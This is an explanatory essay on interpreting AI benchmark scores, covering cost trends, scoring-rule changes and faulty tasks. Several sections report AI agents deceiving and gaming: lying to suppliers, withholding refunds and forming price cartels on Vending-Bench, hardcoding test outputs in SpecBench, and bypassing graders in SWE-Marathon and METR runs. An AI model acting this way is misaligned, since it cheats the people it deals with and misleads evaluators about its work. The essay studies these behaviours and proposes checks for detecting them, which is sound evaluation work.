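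Gundlach and colleagues tracked the cheapest ways to reach a given score, while Zhu estimated prices across the whole market. Zhu also used the price per token, which leaves out any change in how many tokens a task takes. Zhu's data were too weak to show whether the price of a completed task had risen or fallen, and Zhu withdrew an earlier finding that it had fallen. The main problem was that the token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023. Zhu's task data can't test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's frontier.

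The gap between the two trends could be even wider in open-ended games, which Gundlach and colleagues did not study. These games have no maximum score, so the cost of setting a record can keep rising as long as more computing raises the score and someone will pay for it.

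## Checking how a high score was obtained

A record score doesn't show how the agent earned it, even if the reader knows what it cost and how noisy it is. In the fishing game, one agent might earn more than its rivals by building a boat early and testing the grounds, another by exploiting a fault that lets it sell the same fish twice, and a third by selling rotten fish and never paying the refunds it promises customers.

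The first agent simply played well. The second used an exploit, a strategy that raises the score through a feature the designers did not mean to reward. Researchers call an agent's behaviour reward hacking when it raises the measured score but fails to serve the score's purpose. Selling the same fish twice is reward hacking if the purpose is to measure skill at fishing. The third agent may have broken no rule of the game, but the game's designers would condemn the same conduct in a real shop.

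A benchmark's designers decide what counts as an exploit, since they know what they wanted to measure. This can be hard because an exploit need not break a rule. For example, stockpiling fish to raise a peak cooking rate uses only ordinary RuneScape actions. Designers can also ban a strategy, and EBR-bench bans one card. They have less authority over what counts as misconduct. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in most countries even if a game rewards it, and a company that wants to use an agent must decide for itself what else it would not tolerate.

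### Lies, refunds and cartels on Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench 2 instructs the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after a year. Claude Opus 4.6 took the record in February 2026 with $8,018, against Gemini 3 Pro's $5,478. According to Inc., Andon Labs reported that the model "took concerning actions more often than prior models". For example, it offered one customer a $3.50 refund, then reconsidered and never paid it. The website Claude World reports that the agent's review of the year listed avoiding refunds among its successes and estimated that this had saved hundreds of dollars.

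It lied to suppliers too. It got a 40% price cut from one by claiming to be a loyal customer that ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from that supplier. But it had also bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier. It also quoted rival prices that appeared nowhere in the simulation.

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email one another. Customers almost always choose the cheapest option, which pushes agents to cut prices. Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals into a price-fixing cartel, and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Futurism reports that it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers, denied doing so months later, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to rivals in trouble.

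In late May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and found no instance of the other deceptive behaviour. Twelve days later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the old pattern in Claude Fable 5, which told a supplier about a cheaper competing distributor that did not exist. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did.

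Five runs are too few to establish a tendency, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of its 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of its 12. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if both models were equally inclined to form cartels. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude, but the share of its emails that proposed coordination was also more than double Opus 4.8's.

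By the end of July, Andon Labs had tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 against one another. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's report that Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for drinks, then cut its own price to $2.14 once the others had agreed. The drinks cost $1.50 each, so the cut reduced Sol's margin from 65 cents to 64. If three machines split 300 daily sales equally, each makes a profit of $65 a day at the agreed price, but an agent that wins all 300 sales by charging a cent less makes $192. Part of an Arena score therefore depends on how readily the other agents trust a promise.

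| Model | Findings published | Vending-Bench 2 balance | Conduct in either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 | Lies to suppliers, unpaid refunds, cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | $10,937 | Lies about refunds, cartels, use of supply to dictate a rival's prices |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Cartels, less often |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Well below Opus 4.7 | Lies to a supplier, proposals for cartels |
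| Claude Opus 5 | By August 2026 | $11,182 | Invented supplier quotes, ignored complaints, broken truces |

The $11,182 balance reported for Opus 5 probably comes from the single-agent test. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) presents it as the model's average in the three-way contest, but the same figure appears on the single-agent leaderboard, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Sol won the Arena runs. TechRepublic also counts 11 broken truces for Opus 5, two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, so if Sol did win, the agent that broke the most truces did not come first.

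### How much the misconduct was worth

The three highest balances in the table belong to models that lied, but the run records show faults unrelated to honesty that better explain much of the difference. Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, and in one run it spent more than $9,000 on a worthless "membership". It often left its machine mostly empty. It also did much better at high reasoning effort than at maximum, where it used about five times as many reasoning tokens and compacted its history more than twice as often.

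Lying and colluding don't always produce a high score. Fable 5 did both and still finished well below Opus 4.7 at every effort level. It also came last in the Arena, behind GPT-5.5, which refused every cartel.

Unpaid refunds probably made only a modest difference for Opus 4.6. Its lead over Gemini 3 Pro was $2,540, so even a saving of $900 would account for only about a third of it. Lies to suppliers could matter more, since profit depends heavily on purchase prices. In the invented breakdown of the $63,000 estimate, a 40% cut in the purchase price raises the final balance by 40%. But Opus 4.6 placed only one more order with the supplier that gave it that discount, and a firm, honest negotiator might have got a similar price elsewhere. Andon Labs could measure the effect of the lies by letting the simulated suppliers check a customer's claims and rerunning the same models.

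### What "whatever it takes" explains

One reading of these results is that the agents were following instructions. Andon Labs told them to do whatever it took, put them in a game, and gave them a way to contact competitors. In one run, Opus 4.8 reasoned that price coordination "isn't flagged as against rules here", though the Arena does have a tool for reporting unfair behaviour. People who bluff at poker aren't necessarily dishonest elsewhere. Similarly, an agent that suspects it is in a simulation may see its customers as part of a game.

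The other reading is that the agents showed what they will do when told to maximise a number. Real managers give such instructions, usually without listing every law they expect their staff to follow. Fable 5 seems to have known what it was doing. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered it again as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability".

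The second reading has more support, because models behaved so differently on the same benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, refused to collude on the grounds that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. GPT-5.5 never joined a cartel. Fable 5 itself refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to make it. The instruction may well have encouraged misconduct, but it did not prevent models from refusing.

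These tests are weaker evidence of how the same models would treat real customers, because many of the agents' justifications rested on the belief that nobody would suffer, which would be harder to sustain in a real shop. But Andon Labs thought that when Opus 4.8 declined to misbehave, it did so mostly from fear of a penalty, which is a poor safeguard where nobody is checking. A useful next test would run each model with the current instruction, then again with "within the law, and without deceiving anyone" added. If the misconduct disappeared, a business could prevent much of it with one sentence. The change in the balance would also show how much of the score depended on misconduct.

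### Measuring the gap between visible and hidden tests

Andon Labs found the misconduct by reading what the agents wrote. Researchers can also look for reward hacking numerically, using software benchmarks. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). The agents could run visible tests, each of which checked one feature, as often as they liked. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a hidden test requires all three in one query.

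The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

An agent that passes 95% of the visible tests and 50% of the hidden ones has a gap of 45 percentage points. The specification requires every combination in the hidden set, so a correct program would pass both sets of tests.

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.2-Codex in the Codex harness, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, and six other models in OpenCode. Nearly all came close to a full score on the visible tests. Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 points, depending on how it searched for better versions of its program. Longer programs tended to have larger gaps. The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, although code size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

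In the most blatant case, Codex produced a C "compiler" that stored the correct outputs for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the fake because its visible score was higher. A tester who reports the best of many attempts could make the same mistake.

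Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Most gaps came from features that worked alone but not together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. (That task has just 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine points.) Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a reward hacking gap, which is too strong a name. They also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had built under human supervision, without using SpecBench. It could not have been written to game SpecBench's tests, yet it had a gap of 14.5 points, almost entirely because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. A gap can therefore also arise from ordinary omissions in testing. A gap of zero doesn't show good work either, because a program that fails every test also has no gap. A large gap is a reason to read the code, which may show what caused it.

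The same problem affects open-ended optimisation. In an earlier study of ten ALE-Bench problems, Zhao and colleagues found that 46.8% of optimisation runs improved the score on the visible cases without improving it on the hidden ones. ALE-Bench's published ranks use hidden cases, so improving only the visible score would not raise a rank. The rate rose from 44.1% to 64.8% when the agents were asked to review their work for reward hacking after every significant gain.

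### How often agents try

Deliberate attempts to cheat are more common when agents have hours to look for ways to do so. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran 13 combinations of model and harness on 20 large software tasks, five times each. The tasks included rebuilding existing programs and copying commercial websites, with time limits of two to ten hours. A language model then scored the record of each of the 1,300 runs from 0 to 1 for signs of cheating.

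In 13.8% of runs, the agent took at least one step towards an exploit, such as probing the grading software. In 10.2%, or 132 runs, it submitted work that contained a clear attempt to bypass the grader. None of those 132 runs earned any reward. GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26.0% of its 200 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22.0%, and Claude Opus 4.7 in only one of 200.

Claude Opus 4.7 is also one of the models that lied about refunds on Vending-Bench. A model that doesn't tamper with the grader may still mistreat a simulated customer, so testers need to check for both.

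Desai and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because the audit can find only exploits that leave a trace. They found that no exploit succeeded, but an agent that fooled the grader without leaving a trace would have counted as an honest success. Reward hacking also varied by harness. In a sample of failed runs, it accounted for 57% of GPT-5.5's failures in one harness and 24% in another, so reports of cheating rates should specify both the model and the harness.

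### One model with three time horizons

When testers catch an agent cheating, they have to decide what score to give it. That decision changed the result by a factor of more than 20 when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon in June 2026. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR says a model cheats when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

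| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The rule for counting cheating can greatly change a model's score. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester drops those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so changes in the results on long tasks can shift it a lot. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day. Both of the higher estimates are therefore well beyond the length of the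 longest task.

Counting cheating as success is the hardest choice to defend, because a model that finds the answer in a hidden file has not shown that it can do the work. Dropping attempts that involved cheating can inflate the score too, because a model may cheat mainly on tasks it can't solve. Here, dropping them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR's usual rule is the best choice for the headline figure, since it counts only work the model did as asked. But the resulting 11.3 hours could overstate Sol's ability, because METR may have missed some cheating, or understate it, because Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if it had tried to do them honestly. METR does not regard any of the three figures as robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

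### Checking a suspicious score

Suppose an agent averages 700 coins over several 100-turn runs of the fishing game. Honest play can't earn more than 480, so the agent must have found something the designers missed. Most open-ended benchmarks have no such limit to reveal an exploit, so testers should check how an agent got any surprisingly high score.

The tester should start by reading X's best run and its median run in full. The best run is the most likely to contain an exploit, and the median run shows whether X normally relies on it. If X sells fish twice in both runs, the fault probably affects its average score a good deal. Few people can read every run in full when the records are as long as SWE-Marathon's, which average 27 million tokens. A language model can screen them, as Desai and colleagues' did, but a person should check a sample, including some runs that the model marked as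 honest.

Next, the tester removes the suspected feature and runs both agents again. Y is the control, because removing the feature might also make honest fishing harder. On Vending-Bench, the equivalent would be to make the simulation pay every promised refund automatically, or to switch off email between agents in the Arena. The tester also has to read the new runs, in case X has found another exploit.

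A further set of runs uses conditions that neither agent's developers have seen, such as new fishing grounds with different yields. This catches an agent that has memorised the best ground instead of looking for it. The results might look like this.

| Version of the game | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 700 | 400 |
| Fault repaired | 380 | 395 |
| Fault repaired, new grounds | 370 | 390 |

When the tester repairs the fault, X loses 320 coins and Y loses five, so nearly all of X's lead came from the exploit. The remaining difference is small enough that it could be noise.

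The tester should publish both the original and the repaired scores. Earlier models played the original version, so only the original score can be compared with theirs, but the repaired score better measures how well X fishes. If the problem is misconduct instead of a fault in the game, the tester could print a count of the misconduct beside the balance, such as the number of refunds the agent promised and never paid.

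## Reading a steep rise on a new benchmark

Suppose the best model's score on a new benchmark is 0.7% in the first quarter, then 1.8%, 4.7%, 12%, 27%, 50% and 73%. In the first nine months the score rises by 11 points, and in the next nine it rises by 61. This looks like a breakthrough, but the scores come from a formula in which ability grows by exactly one unit every quarter:

s = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

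Here *a* is the model's ability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and e is about 2.718. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The formula describes a logistic curve.

| Quarter | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0.7% | – |
| 2 | −4 | 1.8% | 1.1 |
| 3 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 |
| 4 | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 |
| 5 | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 |
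| 7 | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 |
| 8 | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 |
| 9 | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 |

A reader can recover the steady growth by converting each score to its log odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), as in the second column of the table. On that scale, going from 1.8% to 4.7% is as much progress as going from 50% to 73%. The steep middle is evidence of faster progress on that benchmark only if the steps in log odds also get larger. The conversion is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. On a benchmark with 100 tasks, one lucky success could turn 1% into 2%, which is most of a step.

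Designers also tend to release benchmarks just before scores start to rise steeply, because a test is useless if models already pass it or if nobody expects progress on it for years. When Epoch AI was choosing a game for EBR-bench, it wanted one where models started out weak but nothing obvious prevented them from improving. A steep rise within a year or so of release is therefore fairly likely even if ability grows at a constant rate.

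How steep a rise looks can depend on the benchmark's difficulty setting, as in SpireClimb, which is based on the card game Slay the Spire. Ou and Chen (2026) report in *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* that the best models now win more than 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. According to Epoch AI, models were struggling to beat the game six months earlier. If they were then winning 5% of games at the easiest setting, the rise to 90% is a gain of about 5.1 in log-odds. If the same gain produced the 20% at the hardest setting, models would have started there at about one win in 700. The same improvement in ability would then have raised the win rate by 85 percentage points at the easiest setting and by about 20 at the hardest.

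### What EBR-bench found at launch

EBR-bench is a good case to study because its scores rose sharply between July and December 2026, and Epoch AI changed the test several times in that period. In each run, an agent plays the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times, takes notes, and tries to complete as many of the 21 objectives as it can in the last two playthroughs. At launch, some runs had 30 playthroughs.

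The launch report found no sign that models improved with practice. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but only because they started higher. Epoch AI traced much of the models' weakness to a rule called fatigue. Damage removes cards from the player's deck instead of reducing health, as it does in most games. The day ends when the deck is empty, so a player who takes too much fatigue runs out of time to pursue objectives.

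| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds in a day |
|---|---|---|
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

These figures fit the formula 24 / (1 + *f*), where 24 is the number of cards in the deck and *f* is the fatigue per round. A player seems to use one card a round and lose *f* more to fatigue. The models had about half as many rounds as the expert, and only two or three more than a player choosing at random.

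The models also explored little. A player builds a new deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. The main choices alone give 32 types of deck. In the playthroughs meant for learning, every model used its most-used type at least half the time, and at least one model used no other type. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the newer Opus 4.8.

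When Epoch AI gave the models a guide containing all the advice that one experienced player could think of, they completed between 2 and 3.5 more objectives. Their failure to discover good strategies therefore explained only part of the gap to the expert, who had completed 20 objectives. (A more detailed guide later helped more.)

At launch, Epoch AI had run each model only one to three times, and the expert baseline relied on one player's memory of a recent playthrough. The title, "AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice", fairly summarised those runs, but they were not strong evidence that the models couldn't learn the game.

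### The human baseline

Between 15 July and 15 August, Epoch AI recruited 15 people to play under conditions close to the agents'. They used a text interface built on the same game engine, had the same information, and knew that only their final two playthroughs would count. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with a 25% bonus for completing 10 objectives and another 25% for completing 15. Epoch AI described 10 as "better than AI", so it evidently thought models were scoring below 10 in mid-July. The best player completed all 21.

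This is a much better baseline than one expert's recollection or the single beginner who played Vending-Bench. But the players came from the designers' personal and professional networks, and their experience of the game varied, so their average is not a typical person's. Epoch AI also excluded two players who dropped out early. If, for example, the other 13 averaged 12 objectives and these two would have averaged 4, including them would have lowered the average to 10.9.

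Players could also stop before the tenth playthrough if they declared in advance that their next two would be scored. This was sensible, since each playthrough takes an experienced player two to four hours and probably takes a beginner longer. But it means some human scores may reflect less practice than the agents had.

### GPT-6 Astra and the banned card

Epoch AI reported in October that GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. If an attempt means a full run, which counts the better of two playthroughs, Astra could have reached that rate with only 29% of its scored playthroughs being perfect. But an agent that had worked out how to exploit the card would probably get a perfect score more often than that.

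The card lets a player skip much of the work of managing fatigue and travelling efficiently, the skills earlier models lacked. If it removed all fatigue, the formula above would give 24 rounds in a day, about three times as many as GPT-5.5 had. Earlier models had played the card, but none had used it to its full potential.

On 22 September, Epoch AI removed the card from the game and from all the reference material. It said that Astra's approach was legitimate and that the best human player had also used it, but that it wanted to measure broad learning rather than whether a model could find "one weird trick". That aim is reasonable, but a good player should use the eight practice playthroughs to search the large set of cards for one that transforms the game. The ban therefore also excluded the most impressive thing Astra had done.

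Measuring how much the card contributed takes four scores. The ones below are invented.

| | Card allowed | Card banned |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 8 | 8 |
| Newer model | 20 | 13 |

The newer model leads by 12 objectives when the card is allowed and by five when it is banned. Seven of the 12 therefore depend on the card, and the other five reflect better play in general. In the real case, the leaderboard shows Astra only with the card banned, and Epoch AI leaves its results with the card out of the charts. The perfect scores came from runs with the card allowed, so they are not directly comparable with the scores on the leaderboard.

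Epoch AI also ran several older frontier or near-frontier models with the card banned and found no significant effect on their scores. This would be expected if those models had never used the card well, but it is weak evidence when there are few runs. Suppose each model had five runs with the card and five without, and its scores typically varied by two objectives. The margin of error on the difference would be about 2.9 objectives, so the card could have added one or two objectives to an older model's score without the test detecting it. An effect of that size would still be small compared with Astra's jump.

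Epoch AI replaced the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 with results from the new version. All the other older scores and the human scores date from before the ban. A model that now scores 18 without the card may be playing better than a person who scored 18 with it, so the ban makes comparisons with people slightly unfair to the models.

### Changes to scoring, compaction and sample size

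The card ban was one of several changes that Epoch AI made in less than three months.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July | The better of the last two playthroughs counts, instead of the average of the final fifth | Raises them |
| 27 July | At least ten runs per model, instead of one to three | Makes them less noisy |
| 27 July | Compaction at about 90% of the model's context window, instead of at 250,000 tokens | Depends on the model |
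| 11 August | Models run at both thresholds, and the better score counts | Raises some of them |
| 21 August | The prompt states more clearly that agents must discover the objectives | Unknown |
| 27 August | A fault in the game engine repaired | Unknown |
| 22 September | Card banned, 250,000 tokens for all except Claude Fable models, five runs per model | Lowers Astra's, makes all of them noisier |

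If a model's playthroughs typically vary by two objectives, counting only the better of two playthroughs raises its score by about 1.1 objectives on average, or five percentage points. The chart still shows scores from before 27 July for models that Epoch AI did not retest. Readers can recognise these older scores by their missing error bars.

The effect of compaction was larger for some models. The lower threshold raised GPT-5.5's score by about 2.8 objectives and lowered Claude Fable 5's by about 2.5, but it changed the scores of the other three models tested by less than one. The original version had used the lower threshold for every model, so the July change probably lowered GPT-5.5's score by almost three objectives, and the August change reversed that drop. A comparison of its late-July and August scores would have shown a large rise even though the model had not changed.

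Epoch AI cut the number of runs from ten to five so that it could run more kinds of experiment. This makes the 90% intervals on the leaderboard about 64% wider. If a model's scores have a standard deviation of two objectives, the interval grows from about ±1.2 objectives to ±1.9. That is a reasonable trade when models differ by ten objectives, but not when they differ by only two.

### The outside audit

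Epoch AI also hired an auditing organisation, Generality Labs, to examine the benchmark. On 31 July, Generality Labs reviewed the original version, which Epoch AI had replaced four days earlier. The auditors found the game extremely well constructed, apart from a fault in the engine. They thought it worked less well as a test of learning, because an agent could learn only through its notes and the summaries made at compaction, and the set-up made poor use of both.

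| The auditors' suggestion | Epoch AI's response |
|---|---|
| Run agents without notes or compaction, to isolate their effect | Partly accepted: compare full runs with runs of only two playthroughs |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because keeping good notes is part of the test |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, found little effect and stopped because of the cost |
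| Warn agents before compaction, and time it to fit the game | Declined, because coping with compaction is part of the test |
| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, to test models as people are likely to use them |

Epoch AI's replies are consistent, since in each case it chose to measure how models perform with little help. But that choice limits what a low score can show. If an agent fills its notes with irrelevant anecdotes and its score stays flat, it did not learn under those conditions, but it might have with a weekly reminder to tidy its notes. Epoch AI accepts that EBR-bench probably does not measure the upper limit of what models can learn.

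The last refusal is the hardest to judge, because companies' compaction methods may differ in quality, and part of any gap between two models may come from the software that summarises their histories. The choice between a common harness and each provider's own raises the same problem. Running a few models with a common compaction method and again with their providers' own would show whether it matters here.

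### What Astra's jump is evidence of

Astra's perfect scores show that it could find a very strong strategy in an unfamiliar game and carry it out well enough to match the best human player. Earlier models had the same card and rules but did not manage this. The scores are poor evidence that Astra had become good at managing fatigue, since the card made that skill much less important.

They are also poor evidence that Astra learned through practice. Agents can look up any card before they play, so Astra might have recognised the strategy by reading. The records of its runs would show when it first used the card properly. If it did so in the first playthrough, it had worked out the strategy from the text, but if it first did so in the sixth, after losing several times, it had probably learned from experience.

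The comparison that Epoch AI introduced in July is a more direct test. It is an agent's score in a run of ten playthroughs minus its score in a run of two, which leaves no time to practise. At the time of the audit, the difference was close to zero or negative for every model. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives from the extra playthroughs in one setting, and other frontier models had gained two or three. If those results came from five runs of each kind with the variation assumed above, a gain of five would be well outside the margin of 2.9. A gain of two or three by one model could be luck, but gains of that size by several models are more convincing.

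These gains are much smaller than Astra's perfect scores, but they contradict the launch title more clearly. They can't be compared directly with human learning, because Epoch AI measured human learning as the difference between a person's first two playthroughs and their last two. People knew the first two did not count and may have tried less hard to score, though Epoch AI saw no sign of this in the records.

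### A 25-fold rise on RuneBench

A rise in a log score looks smaller than the rise in the underlying rate. Suppose the best score on RuneBench climbed from 4.1 to 7.3 over a series of model releases. Those scores correspond to typical rates of about 59 and 1,480 XP a minute, so the rate would have risen by a factor of 25.

Much of that 25-fold factor could come from agents failing at fewer skills rather than finding faster methods. A model that earned 700 XP a minute in ten skills and nothing in the other six would score 4.1. If a later model earned 700 in all 16, it would score 6.55. Fixing the six failures would have raised the typical rate by a factor of about 12. To reach 7.3, the model would then need to roughly double its rate in every skill. Both changes are improvements for a user, but the first mostly reflects greater reliability and the second better methods. The separate skill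 scores would show how much came from each.

The failures might also have disappeared because Bittker improved the library that agents use. Rerunning one old model with the current library would settle this in about eight hours.

The larger number of entries matters less. If every entry were equally good, the top score among 103 would still probably be higher than the top score among 25, by about 0.55 standard deviations, through luck alone. *RuneBench* attributes significant noise to the small number of runs, so suppose luck typically moves an entry's score by 0.44, which is what a strong model loses by failing one skill. The extra entries would then raise the top score by about 0.24, less than a tenth of the rise from 4.1 to 7.3. But a difference of 0.24 could easily decide who comes first on a benchmark where the leaders are close together.

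### Faulty tasks and SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro helps show how faulty tasks affect a trend, although it is not open-ended. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes 1,865 programming tasks from 41 projects. The agent must fix a bug or add a feature, and the grading works as in SWE-bench Verified. A typical solution changes about 107 lines across four files. At launch, the best results on the 731 public tasks were 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1, while top models were already passing more than 70% of SWE-bench Verified.

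A task can be faulty in two ways. Its tests may reject correct solutions because they require something the instructions don't mention, such as a specific function name, or they may accept wrong solutions because they check too little. Suppose an audit found that 30% of the public tasks rejected correct solutions. A model that solved all the other tasks would then be expected to score only 70%, and GPT-5's 23.3% would correspond to about a third of those tasks.

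Suppose a later model scored 80%. It would have passed at least a third of the tasks that reject correct solutions. It might have guessed the missing details, remembered the project's real fix from its training data, or found a way around the tests. Or the auditors might have been too strict in judging those tasks faulty. A score above the apparent maximum is a reason to read the solutions to the faulty tasks before drawing conclusions about the model's ability.

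Faults that stay the same can't explain a rise by themselves, because every model faces them. They usually make a rise look smaller, since they limit how high scores can go. But repairing them can create a rise. For example, Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. A model that could solve 60% of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones would score 34% on the original version and 60% after repairs. If a chart compared this model's score on the repaired version with an older model's score on the original, 26 points of the rise would come from the repairs.

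To avoid this in its general index, Epoch AI divides scores on the original version by the share of sound problems, so a score of 34% becomes 60%. It also ignores the original score if the model has a score on the repaired version. The division assumes that no model passes a faulty problem, so it would overstate the ability of a model that had memorised the faulty answers.

Benchmark faults are common enough to check for routinely. In October 2026, Epoch AI announced verdicts on four more benchmarks and rated three of them flawed. It did not have enough information to reach a verdict on four others.

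SWE-bench Pro also has private tasks, which help to test whether a model was trained on the public ones. Scale Labs made 276 of these tasks from 18 private codebases obtained through partnerships with start-ups. In this comparison, GPT-5 passed 23.1% of the public tasks and 14.9% of the private ones, while Claude Opus 4.1 passed 22.7% and 17.8%. GPT-5's drop is too large to be luck, but Opus 4.1's could be. Neither drop proves that the model had seen the public tasks, because the private ones may be harder.

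Changes in the gap between public and private scores are more informative than its size at launch. For GPT-5 to go from 23.1% to 80% on the public tasks, its log-odds of success would have to rise by about 2.6. The same rise would take it from 14.9% to about 70% on the private tasks. If a new model scored 80% on the public tasks and 70% on the private ones, its progress would look general. If it scored only 40% on the private ones, much of its public score would probably be due to training on the public tasks or very similar ones.

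### Checks for each explanation

Each possible explanation of a steep rise predicts something different about a further test.

| Explanation | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better models | Run the old and new models on the current test with the same settings | Most of the gap remains |
| One discovered strategy | Ban the strategy, or explain it to the old model | The new model falls back, or the old one catches up |
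| Changed method | Score the old model under both versions of the test | The old model's score rises too |
| Better elicitation | Give the old model the new harness, tools and effort setting | The old model's score rises too |
| Training on similar tasks | Give both models new tasks that need the same skills | The gap shrinks |
| More entries | Run the leading entry again on new seeds | Its score falls back towards its rivals' |
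| Faulty tasks | Audit the tasks and score every model on the sound ones | The rise shrinks or disappears |

Several of these may be true at once. Astra was a better model, had found a particular strategy, and was playing EBR-bench under different rules from those GPT-5.5 first played under. The checks are still useful because each one removes a single difference and shows how much of the rise remains.

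When a new model discovers a strategy, testers can learn more by explaining it to an older model than by banning it. Suppose a tester gave GPT-5.5 a paragraph on how to use the banned card. If GPT-5.5 then completed 20 objectives, Astra's advantage would have come almost entirely from discovering the strategy. If it still completed only ten, Astra must also have been much better at carrying out the strategy. Epoch AI already has a step-by-step strategy guide that it could adapt for this test.

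Elicitation is easy to confuse with progress because a company usually releases a new model and a new harness together. If a report compared a new model's EBR-bench score with subagents to an old model's score without them, the rise would include the gain from using subagents. A much larger mismatch occurred on ARC-AGI-3, where many news reports compared scores that ARC Prize had obtained with different harnesses.

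Training on similar tasks is the hardest explanation to rule out. When EBR-bench launched, Epoch AI thought that focused training could plausibly improve scores, and that companies had probably not made it a priority. They have more reason to do so once a benchmark is public. Slay the Spire scores rose steeply over roughly the same months, and both that game and the one in EBR-bench involve building a deck of cards and managing it over many turns. General improvement could explain both rises, but so could extra training on card games. A steep rise on an equally obscure game with no cards would favour general improvement. SpireClimb includes the sequel to Slay the Spire, which models have probably read less about. A much smaller gain on the sequel would suggest that knowledge of the original explained part of the rise.

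### Running older models on the current test

The most useful of these checks is usually running an old model on the new version of the test. This shows the combined effect of every change other than the model, even if nobody kept a full list of them.

When Epoch AI released the second version of Chess Puzzles, another of its benchmarks, in October 2026, it retested every model it could and stopped showing the old scores, although the two sets were broadly similar. Readers of that chart can ignore the change of version. For EBR-bench, where each run consists of ten long playthroughs, Epoch AI replaced only three older scores, so a line from GPT-5 to the latest model joins scores from several versions of the test.

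Retesting every old model on the current version would be expensive, but retesting one or two would answer most of the question. Suppose an old model completed 6 objectives on the original version and a new model completed 15 on the current one. If the old model now completes 8, the version change accounts for about 2 of the 9-objective gap, and the new model's real lead is 7. Open models are especially suitable for this because a tester can keep a copy for years, while a company can withdraw a model it hosts.

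A new benchmark may have no scores for older models. Testers can then run the leading models of a year earlier, or estimate their results, as Epoch AI did for MirrorCode. This gives a trend from the first day and shows whether performance was already rising when the benchmark appeared.

### Comparing the rise with a general index

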